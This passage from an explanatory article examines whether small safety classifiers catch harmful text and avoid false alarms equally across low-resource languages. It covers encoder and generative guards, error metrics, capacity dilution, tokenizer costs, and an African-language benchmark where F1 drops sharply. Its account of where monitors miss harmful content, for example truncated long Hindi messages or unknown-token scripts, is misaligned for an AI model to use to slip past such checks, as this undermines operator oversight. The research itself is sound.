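# Do Small Safety Classifiers Protect Speakers of Low-Resource Languages Equally?

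## What is a small safety classifier, and what would equal protection mean?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or harmful. Companies run them alongside their chatbots and on social platforms to catch, for example, instructions for building a weapon, encouragement of suicide, or hate speech. The classifier is separate from the guarded model, the large language model that answers the user. A small classifier has up to about 1 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Classifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters are mid-size.

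Most developers have built these tools for English and a few other well-supported languages, as Bansal and Mishra (2025) complain in *CREST*, but people write to AI systems in hundreds of others. Judging whether a small classifier serves a speaker of Hausa or Sinhala as well as a speaker of English requires both measurement and a definition of "as well", because a classifier can fail people in two opposite ways, by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text.

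### Where the classifier sits, and why operators want it small

An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can stop it before the guarded model sees it. An output classifier reads the model's answer. Many operators now use both, because a harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, after several paragraphs, towards a recipe for making a poison. The paper's classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) while the guarded model is still writing, so the operator can cut the answer off. A miss by either classifier does not always lead to harm, because the guarded model may itself refuse.

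On social networks and in comment sections, the classifier often checks what people write to one another, with no model to guard. The best-known example is Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026.

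Size matters to operators because the classifier has to run on every message, including the great majority that are harmless. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a paper on compact classifiers, names the cost of serving as the main limitation of large guards. On an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, open guards of 1 to 9 billion parameters need seconds per request. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder trained for such machines that needs about 24 milliseconds. Bansal and Mishra target phones, laptops, cars and drones, where a local classifier works offline and private messages can stay on the device.

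Some operators use a small classifier to filter messages for a larger one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the messages that touch on the subject, and a slower model that reasons about the safety policy reviews only those. OpenAI sets the small classifiers to high recall, so they should pass on nearly every relevant message and may also pass on many irrelevant ones. Reviewing only the selected messages saves a lot of computing, but it makes protection in each language depend on how well the small classifier handles that language. If the small classifier misses a message about self-harm in Amharic, the larger model never reviews it, even if the larger model handles Amharic well.

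### The two main designs

An encoder processes the whole text at once, relating every token to every other, and turns it into a list of numbers. A classification layer on top, often no more than one matrix multiplication, converts those numbers into a score for each label. One example is LeanGuard, which Na (2026) trained and released in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. It has 395 million parameters and three classification layers on one encoder, which score whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Bansal and Mishra's CREST has the same design but a single layer that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its 279-million and 560-million-parameter versions are both built on XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages.

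A generative classifier is the same kind of language model as a chatbot, further trained to give one type of reply. It takes the message, along with instructions and a list of forbidden categories, and writes its label as text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a widely used family of these classifiers, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and lists 119 languages and dialects as supported. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) introduces another generative classifier with a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

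Generative models take time to write because they need one pass through all their parameters for each token. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed their own 0.3-billion-parameter encoder against larger generative guards on the same graphics chip. On a short text, the encoder took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion Qwen3Guard took 426. Size explains only part of this difference. The 4-billion Qwen3Guard took 421 milliseconds, almost as long as the 8-billion version. Google's 27-billion ShieldGemma took 85, but it writes only a yes or no, while Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict.

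Some classifiers combine features of both designs. HaloGuard 2.0 is built on a generative model with 0.8 billion parameters, but it uses an added classification layer to score every token of the answer instead of writing a verdict. GLiGuard is an encoder, but it takes descriptions of its labels as part of the input, which gives it some of the flexibility of a generative guard.

| Classifier | Developers | Parameters | Design | Languages |
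|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Zaratiana and colleagues | 0.3 billion | encoder | tested in English |
| LeanGuard | Na | 395 million | encoder | tested in English |
| CREST | Bansal and Mishra | 279 and 560 million | encoder | 100 listed |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen Team | 0.6 billion (also 4 and 8) | generative | 119 listed |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Lenin and colleagues | 0.8 billion | generative base, token-level layer | English; a second version for 17 languages |

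Small classifiers perform well in English. Na's encoder, with 395 million parameters, matched a generative guard with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Both were trained on the same examples. Such results are why operators feel safe choosing small classifiers, but they don't show how well those classifiers work in Hausa.

### What counts as a low-resource language

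A low-resource language has little digital text, or few labelled examples, for a model to learn from, regardless of how many people speak it. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes by their number of labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages. They put 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, into the bottom class, for languages with almost none of either. One class in the lower half includes Irish and Maltese as well as Amharic, which they list as having 22 million speakers. Of two national languages they compared, the one with about 29 million native speakers had 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the one with about 18 million had 5,500.

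Web text shows the same mismatch. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) gives several languages' shares of one crawl by Common Crawl, whose archive many developers use to train language models. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, made up 0.0415% of the crawl, while Panjabi, with more than 100 million, made up 0.0074%. The software that identifies languages may undercount Panjabi, since most of its speakers live in Pakistan and write in a different script from those in India, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap per speaker.

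*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that datasets and tools are concentrated in languages with many speakers and an official role, while small and endangered languages have very little of either. But having many speakers doesn't guarantee that a language is well resourced, and the term "low-resource" is used loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on such languages and found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited missing software, a shortage of experts or few speakers. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes papers that apply the term to Arabic, Japanese and even Chinese.

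Papers on safety classifiers also use "low-resource" loosely. Bansal and Mishra count Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource, but Joshi and colleagues put Swahili in the same class as Amharic, and Thai takes up nearly as much of the Common Crawl archive as Danish. So when a developer reports good results "in low-resource languages", readers need to know which languages were tested. The kind of data that is scarce also matters, because a language may have plenty of ordinary text online but no collection of messages that its speakers have marked as safe or harmful.

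### How to count a classifier's mistakes

Most classifiers give each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system flags messages that score above a threshold set by the operator. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier passes as safe. The false alarm rate is the share of safe messages that it flags as harmful. Researchers also often report recall, which is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches (one minus the miss rate), and precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

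F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of harmful messages caught, divided by that doubled number plus all misses and false alarms. Misses and false alarms therefore count equally, and F1 alone does not show which error a classifier makes more often.

A hypothetical test has 500 harmful and 500 safe messages in each of two languages. In language A, the classifier has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In language B, its miss rate is 5% and its false alarm rate is 25%.

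| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 400 | 475 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 25 |
| Safe messages flagged | 25 | 125 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.865 | 0.864 |

Four times as many harmful messages get past the filter in language A, while in language B the filter blocks one in four harmless messages. A table of F1 scores would hide this difference and show the two languages as equally well protected. Lenin and colleagues give examples of people affected by false alarms: a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who wants to understand an attack in order to fix the vulnerability, and a historian of chemical warfare.

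The half-and-half test also understates how much false alarms matter in daily use, where harmful messages are rare. Suppose each language sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier misses 20 harmful messages in A and 5 in B, and it blocks 495 safe messages in A and 2,475 in B. In B, it therefore stops 15 more harmful messages than in A but blocks 1,980 more safe ones, or 132 for each additional harmful message stopped. F1 falls to 0.24 in A and 0.07 in B, although the classifier has not changed. Miss rate and false alarm rate do not change with the share of harmful messages, so they are a better basis than F1 for comparing languages.

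A classifier's recall and false alarm rate depend on its threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports results at two thresholds for a classifier built on BERT, an older encoder whose standard versions have 110 and 340 million parameters. At a threshold of 0.48, it had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.93. At 0.13, it caught every harmful item in the test, but precision dropped to 0.63. The accuracy figures imply that the test was half harmful and half safe, and that the false alarm rate rose from 6% to 59%. F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.77, which gives little idea of how the change would affect users.

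Generative classifiers also have a kind of threshold. Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" where people or policies disagree, and the operator decides whether to treat this as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice can greatly change the model's score. On the prompts of RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 41.7 out of 100 in loose mode and 75.5 in strict mode. But in the Qwen Team's own tests, strict mode lowered the same model's score on ToxicChat, a set of real English chatbot prompts, from 77.7 to 65.1. The team's headline average for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing what people will write.

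Some tests cannot measure false alarms because they contain only harmful prompts. This was true of all five public benchmarks that da Cruz Filho and colleagues assembled for their classifiers, so a program that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. To measure false alarms, they set aside 600 harmless prompts, all in English, many of them chosen because they look dangerous at first sight.

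### What equal protection could mean

One natural reading of equal protection is that a classifier should miss the same share of harmful messages in every language. This standard suits cases where a single miss can be grave, such as encouragement to suicide. Another reading is that false alarm rates should be equal, so that a harmless question in Amharic is no more likely to be refused than the same question in English. This standard concerns people who have done nothing wrong, which is nearly everybody.

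Sometimes an operator can come close to both by setting a separate threshold for each language. Languages A and B above may be such a case. If the scores of harmful and safe messages follow bell curves of the same width, raising B's threshold until its false alarms fall to 5% would bring its miss rate to 25%, close to A's 20%. In that case, the classifier tells harmful from safe messages about equally well in both languages but gives higher scores to both kinds of message in B.

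A separate threshold cannot make up for a classifier that handles one language less well, so that its scores for harmful and safe messages overlap more. Suppose the two bell curves lie three standard deviations apart in English but only two in another language. With false alarms at 5% in both, the classifier misses about 9% of harmful messages in English and 36% in the other language. The operator can lower the second threshold until the miss rate in that language is also 9%, but then 26% of its safe messages set off an alarm. The operator could equalize both error rates only by making the classifier worse in English, which would not improve protection for anyone.

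A classifier with the same miss and false-alarm rates in two languages can still be wrong about flagged messages more often in one of them. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones in both languages, but 1% of messages are harmful in the first language and 5% in the second. Then 15% of flagged messages are harmful in the first language, compared with 49% in the second. If the operator suspends accounts after a flag, a much larger share of the suspended users will be innocent in the language with less abuse.

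Instead of strict equality, an operator could promise a minimum standard, for instance at most 10% misses and 5% false alarms in every language. This gives the operator no reason to make the classifier worse in English, though English speakers could still be better protected. In the example with the bell curves, English would meet the standard, but the other language would not at any threshold. The operator would need a better classifier for that language, or have to send those messages to a larger model or human reviewers. The operator would also need a fairly large test in each language. If a classifier misses 5 out of 100 harmful messages, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

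All of these standards depend on someone having already decided which messages are harmful. A test translated from English usually keeps its English labels, and a classifier can match them perfectly and still miss an insult that any local reader would recognise. Equal protection might therefore mean that the classifier recognises harm as the speakers of each language see it. *FanarGuard* (2025) presents an Arabic filter with this aim that considers cultural norms as well as general safety. The Qwen Team's "controversial" label reflects the same problem but doesn't settle it, because the operator still has to decide what to do with the message.

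Local standards of harm make error rates hard to compare across languages. If the lists of harms differ, a 5% miss rate in Arabic and a 5% miss rate in English do not describe the same protection. A single worldwide list keeps the rates comparable but may be wrong for many of the people it covers. Speakers of the same language also disagree about what is harmful. If most of them consider a teenager's question about being gay harmful, and the labels follow the majority, blocking that question counts as a correct decision and does not raise the language's false alarm rate.

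## Why might a small model serve some languages worse than others?

A safety classifier learns in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns its languages by predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of messages labelled safe or harmful, mostly in English. To recognize a threat in Hausa, the classifier depends on what it learned of Hausa in pretraining and on cross-lingual transfer, in which a skill learned from examples in one language carries over to another. A small model has fewer parameters to share among its languages, which can weaken both its knowledge of Hausa and this transfer. Its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces the model reads, may also handle some languages badly.

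### Many languages in one small model

A multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for all its languages, so training on Russian text changes parameters that the model also uses for Swahili. The change helps both languages when they can share what the model learns, such as a way to represent negation, but otherwise it partly undoes what the model has learned of Swahili. A large model has enough parameters to keep the two languages apart. In a model of fixed size, quality in each language eventually drops as developers add more languages, which researchers call capacity dilution or the curse of multilinguality.

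The best-known evidence comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, the encoder behind CREST. The researchers pretrained models of the same design on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They tested the models on XNLI, a 15-language test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

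Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which gained from what the model learned in the added languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. The average was 71.8% for the model with 7 languages and 67.7% for the one with 100. (The 71.8% is an average over the seven shared languages, not over all 15 in the test.)

Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages. The 7-language model represented each token with 768 numbers, the 30-language model with 960 and the 100-language model with 1,152. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language model, but the 100-language model recovered only part of the loss. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to its vocabulary, the list of text pieces it can process. They had kept the vocabulary at 150,000 entries for all the models, so the 100-language model had fewer entries for each language.

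A bigger vocabulary helps, but it uses up parameters. When XLM-R's developers enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total size the same, average accuracy still rose by 2.8%. The finished XLM-R has 250,000 entries. In its smaller version, each entry is a list of 768 numbers, so the vocabulary takes up 192 million of the 270 million parameters. That leaves only about 80 million to process text in 100 languages. The larger version has about twice as many parameters in total, 550 million. Its vocabulary takes up 256 million, which leaves nearly 300 million for processing, almost four times as many as in the smaller version.

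Sharing a model hurts some languages and helps others. Conneau and colleagues compared their 7-language Wikipedia model with separate models for each language. English accuracy was 84.5% with its own model and 82.3% with the shared one, while Urdu accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. Wikipedia has too little Urdu for a model to learn the language well from that alone, so Urdu gained more from transfer from the other languages than it lost by sharing capacity with them. A model trained only on a low-resource language may therefore perform worse than a shared model, even a crowded one.

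In the XLM-R experiments, adding languages also changed how much each language contributed to training and how many vocabulary entries it had. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Its models read text as images, so they have no vocabulary to divide up, and the team kept the amount of text and computation per language constant as it went from 4 to 16 languages. With 86 million parameters, the models got worse in the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) on all five sets of tests. A model with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages, did better in those four on all five sets than the smaller model trained on four languages.

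On a standard set of English tests, the 86-million-parameter model scored 78.7 when trained on English alone and 73.3 when trained on 16 languages. The English-only model was trained on four times as much English, so limited capacity may explain only part of the difference. But the 307-million-parameter model scored 79.6 with the smaller amount of English, so a larger model can make better use of the text it has in a language. Extra capacity did not reliably help with writing systems that were missing from the training text.

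### How developers divide up the training text

If a model trained on text in proportion to what exists online, it would hardly ever see the smaller languages. Developers therefore show it more of them than their natural share. Conneau and colleagues used this rule:

share of language i = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_K^α)

Here pᵢ is the language's natural share of the text, K is the number of languages, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Lowering α from 1 to 0 moves the languages from their natural shares to equal shares. XLM-R uses α = 0.3 because it gave the best overall results. Higher values favored English and French, and lower values favored Swahili and Urdu.

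English and Hausa illustrate the rule's effect. XLM-R's training collection has 300.8 gibibytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa, a ratio of about 1000 to 1. If these were the only two languages, Hausa would make up 1/1001 of the text, or 0.1%. Raising the ratio to the power 0.3 reduces it to 7.9 to 1, so Hausa's share rises to 1/8.9, or about 11%, and English's falls from 99.9% to 89%. Both shares are much smaller when the other 98 languages are included.

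The rule gives Hausa more training time but no new text. In the two-language example, the model trains on each Hausa sentence about 126 times as often as each English one. Repetition is a poor substitute for new text. Conneau and colleagues found that training a model like BERT usually takes at least a few hundred mebibytes of text, which the Hausa collection barely reaches. The collection for Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, falls short at 0.1 gibibytes. More text can make a large difference. A Swahili model pretrained on Wikipedia reached 60.1% on the inference test, while one pretrained on the much larger collection of web text reached 70.8%.

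### A formula for the cost of adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tried to put a number on capacity dilution. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on sets of up to 50 languages and measured the loss in each language. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It rises when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

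L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

- L is the loss in one language.
- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- K is the number of languages.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the amount of training text in the language, in tokens.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the two middle and last terms.
- α and β describe how fast the loss falls as the model or its training text grows. (This α has nothing to do with the α in the sampling rule.)
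- φ describes how much more capacity the model needs as languages are added, and ψ how much more text it needs in each.

The fitted value of φ is 0.11, and a positive value means that adding languages to a model of the same size raises the loss. The value of ψ is −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model learns more languages, because some of what the model learns from one language carries over to others.

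Suppose a developer wants to go from K languages to rK without raising the loss in any of them. To keep the capacity term the same, N^α must grow by the same factor as K^φ, so the number of parameters must grow by a factor of r^(φ/α). Similarly, the text per language changes by a factor of r^(ψ/β), and the total text changes by r times that factor. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues get 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or 32% less text per language.

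Based on these figures, φ/α is about 0.24. With that exponent, going from HaloGuard 2.0's 17 languages to CREST's 100, or 5.9 times as many, would require about 1.5 times the parameters (5.9^0.24). That increase is modest, but it may still make the classifier too large for a phone. The estimate also extrapolates beyond the 50 languages that Longpre and colleagues tested.

If the developer adds the languages without enlarging the model, the capacity term rises by about a fifth. Cutting the number of parameters to a tenth almost triples the term, if α is about 0.45, as the published figures imply. In this formula, a small model's disadvantage therefore comes mainly from its size and less from the number of languages it covers, and it applies to English too.

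In the formula, English and Hausa differ in D, the amount of text. In these experiments, Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training, which real developers rarely do, and they left repetition out of the formula. A more detailed formula in the same paper counts the first reading of a text in full and each further reading for less, so U tokens of unique text in a language can never be worth more than U × (1 + 1/λ) tokens, where λ describes how quickly repetition stops helping. The paper's curves for Hindi and Swahili show such diminishing returns.

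The team also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages with the same script tended to help each other more, or at least interfere less. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner considered. Pairs that interfered with each other in small models did so less in larger ones. Low-resource languages depend most on help from other languages, so choosing a small model may hurt them most.

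None of this converts directly into miss rates or false alarm rates. Loss is an average over all words, while moderation may depend on a few rare ones. If a slur makes up one in 100,000 tokens and a smaller model gives it 1/150 of the probability that a larger model did, the average loss rises by only 0.00005, but the classifier may no longer recognise the slur. Error rates also depend on the labelled messages used in fine-tuning and on the threshold, neither of which appears in the formula.

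Even on ordinary language tests, loss can be a poor guide to accuracy. Conneau and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving after the loss on held-out text had stopped falling. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained on the same amount of English and on 25 other languages mixed in different proportions. Their English losses were nearly identical, at 2.678 and 2.675, but the first model scored 50.1% on English benchmarks and the second 43.2%.

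### How serious is the curse?

Foroutan and colleagues question whether adding languages does much harm. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which English always made up 40%, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When these languages kept their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. English benchmark scores stayed about the same, as did the other languages' average loss.

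Results were worse when Foroutan and colleagues increased the smaller languages' share of the training data, using a rule much like XLM-R's. English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute the harm to the models' finite capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in small languages, rather than to the number of languages.

This result is more reassuring for English than for Hausa. With natural proportions, the last 200 languages add very little text, so unsurprisingly they do not interfere with the others. For the same reason, the model cannot learn much about them. These models also have 3 billion parameters, at least three times as many as a small classifier.

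A mathematical argument also suggests that the curse is avoidable. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how long a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent meaning, must be to represent many languages perfectly. They define a perfect representation as one in which concepts are related to each other in the same way in every language, each concept is closer to its own translations than to any other concept, and the model can still tell the languages apart.

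Their proof builds such a representation from two parts. The first stands for the concept, and is the same for "dog" and the German "Hund". The second stands for the language. It is the same for every German word, so it doesn't affect which concepts are most alike within German. The language parts must be similar enough to keep translations together, but different enough to distinguish the languages. The number of language parts that meet both conditions grows exponentially with their length, so the length needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages, while the smaller XLM-R already uses 768 numbers for each token.

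The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but does not show that training will produce it. It covers only the length of the embeddings, not the many additional parameters a model needs to identify which concept a Hausa sentence expresses. It also assumes that all languages share the same concepts, which Bafna and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This is a serious limitation for a safety classifier, since an insult in one language may have no equivalent in another.

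Bafna and colleagues also trained small encoders on 10 to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions. In four of them, the embeddings got worse as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure of quality held steady or improved, generally because the tested languages kept a lot of training text. This fits with Foroutan and colleagues' finding that adding languages does fairly little harm to those that keep their training text.

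Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found much steeper losses in a very small model. Rahbar trained a model with 1.49 million parameters from scratch to turn informal spellings into standard ones, such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The training was repeated with each number of languages from 1 to 12, using 12 datasets, two of which mix languages. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, where 0 means no better than leaving the text alone. The average score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell 40% to 0.191 with all twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 with English alone to 0.088. The averages exclude Spanish and Italian, where the model always made the text worse overall, though less so when it also learned other languages.

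Each added language brought its own training data, so the model had more data in total as its scores fell. When Rahbar kept the total constant instead, the drop was 52%. Rahbar concludes that the languages were competing for the model's capacity, and that a shortage of data was not the cause. The second experiment does not really support this, because with a fixed total, each language gets less data as more are added. The first is better evidence, but training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words. That allows up to 58 passes through the English data for a model trained only on English, but only about 7 through the combined data for a model trained on all twelve languages. Some of the drop may therefore come from less training on each language.

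Model size probably explains much of the disagreement. Rahbar's model is about 2,000 times smaller than the one in which Foroutan and colleagues found no harm to English. Small safety classifiers are between the two in size, much closer to the larger model. Kesen and colleagues kept both text and practice per language constant and still found harm at 86 million parameters, but could undo it at 307 million. So capacity dilution is real, but its size depends on the model and on how the developer divides the training. There is no reason to expect a sudden collapse when a classifier goes from 50 languages to 100.

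For equal protection, it matters whether the gap between small and large models is wider in low-resource languages than in English. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it is in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*. They compared small and large models from the same family, using one pair with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and another with 1 and 3 billion, in 13 languages ranging from Tamazight to Chinese. For each language, they measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed.

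The small and large models' predictions tended to differ more in languages with less text online. The correlation was moderate, and Paudel and colleagues point out that complex word forms or the lack of a related language in the training text could also contribute. A difference in predictions doesn't necessarily mean the small model is wrong, but the larger model is very likely the better one in most of these languages, so the result suggests that choosing a small model hurts speakers of low-resource languages more.

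### How tokenizers put some languages at a disadvantage

Before a model can process a message, its tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, and adds the combined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while a word in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, may remain split into several. When the method starts from bytes, text in scripts such as Devanagari, which is used for Hindi, also begins as more pieces, because each character takes three bytes in the usual encoding and an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

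In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) compared token counts for 2,009 English sentences and their translations into the languages of India. The tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, uses about 27 tokens on average for an English sentence and 119 for its Hindi translation. The table shows, based on these counts, how much text would fit into 512 tokens, the input limit of multilingual BERT.

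| Language | Tokens compared with English | Tokens per sentence | Sentences in 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Hindi | 4.4 | 119 | 4.3 |
| Bengali | 5.0 | 135 | 3.8 |
| Tamil | 6.1 | 164 | 3.1 |
| Odia | 9.7 | 261 | 2.0 |

If a classifier cuts off its input at 512 tokens, a message of ten such sentences would fit easily in English. In Hindi, the message would need about 1,190 tokens, so the classifier would process less than half of it. It would miss a harmful request at the end, even if it classified Hindi text accurately. An operator can split long messages into parts and check each one, but this takes more time, and a request that is harmful only as a whole may look harmless in parts.

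Classifiers with short input limits often have vocabularies that split low-resource languages into fewer tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared ten tokenizers. With the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, which has a short input limit, Hindi needs 1.8 times as many tokens as English and Bengali needs 1.9 times as many. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the figures are 2.6 and 5.9, but Llama 3 accepts about 131,000 tokens, so few messages would be too long. For classifiers built on models like Llama 3, extra tokens mainly increase processing time and the computing power needed.

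The Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard on the Qwen3 models, and *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) gives token counts for a Qwen3 tokenizer that are close to those for Qwen2.5. Amharic needs 4.1 times as many tokens as English, Burmese 9.0 times and Odia 9.8 times. Low-resource languages in the Latin script need fewer, but Māori and Scottish Gaelic still need more than twice as many as English. The ratio also depends on the subject of the text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Roy, Roy and Patel found a ratio of 4.5 for Bengali with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer on questions about Python code, somewhat below the 5.0 in the table.

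A low token count can also be a bad sign, because the tokenizer may have discarded the text's content. Churchill and Skiena found that multilingual BERT needs only 0.71 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and 0.49 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. They describe Shan as tokenized more than twice as efficiently as English, but it is more likely that the vocabulary lacks the necessary characters, in which case this type of tokenizer replaces a whole word with a single "unknown" token. Kesen and colleagues found this problem in XLM-R with four scripts, including Tibetan and the Ol Chiki script used for Santali. XLM-R turned most of the characters into unknown tokens and did little better than chance on a topic classification test. Fine-tuning on English safety labels would not enable a classifier to recognise a threat whose words had been replaced with unknown tokens.

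Developers can improve tokenizers a great deal, but not always for every language. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hindi took 4.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and only 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o's, whose vocabulary is twice as large. Santali's ratio rose from 12.8 to 13.7. What goes into the vocabulary can matter more than its size. Sarvam-1, an Indian model with only 68,000 entries, needs just 1.1 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, but 7.4 times as many for Urdu. The later Sarvam-30B, with 262,000 entries, needs at most 2.5 times as many for any language tested. A vocabulary of that size would take up a large part of a small classifier's parameters, as it does in XLM-R.

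It is less clear how much fragmentation harms a model's understanding. A model can learn to put fragments back together, but it needs enough examples, and the fragments often have no meaning on their own. Arimbur and colleagues checked whether tokenizers split Hindi and Marathi words between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending. At most 35% of any tokenizer's splits fell between such parts.

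Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the most careful test in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in which of 54 tokenizers they used, and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer affected predictions in every language and tended to matter more in those with less training text. Leaving a language out of the sample used to build the tokenizer made predictions worse in every language they studied.

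Giving low-resource languages a larger part of that sample does not necessarily solve the problem. When Meister and colleagues did this, predictions in those languages got worse, especially when the models were trained repeatedly on the same text. One possible reason is that a larger vocabulary for a language contains more rare entries, and each appears too seldom in the little text available. Sentences would then have fewer tokens, but the model would have learned those tokens less well.

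How people type also matters. Many Hindi speakers write in Latin letters and mix in English words. On social media posts like these, Arimbur and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 tokenizer needed only 1.4 times as many tokens as for the English translations, compared with 4.4 times for Hindi in its own script. Such a message takes less compute to check and is less likely to exceed an input limit. But the classifier may not understand it, because there may be little training text in that spelling. For example, XLM-R's training data has 8.4 gibibytes of Bengali in Bengali script and 0.5 in Latin letters.

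## Do existing safety classifiers do worse in low-resource languages?

Most safety classifiers that researchers have tested make more mistakes in low-resource languages than in English, but the size of the gap varies widely. Some small classifiers do nearly as well in Indonesian as in English, while one of them cannot tell harmful prompts from safe ones in Burmese at all.

### A test in ten African languages

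*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test in African languages. It starts from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers from AI systems. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question the researchers selected, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how an assistant should answer in that country. Other language models then wrote two short conversations, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. The classifier has to flag the second.

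Google Translate produced the African-language versions. After removing poor translations, the researchers had 2,307 test items in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They tested eight safety classifiers and seven general-purpose language models under three conditions: policy and conversation both in English, policy in English and conversation in the African language, and both in the African language.

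| Model | Parameters | Rules | F1, all English | F1, English policy, African conversation | F1, all African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 8 billion | fixed | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | fixed | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | fixed | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
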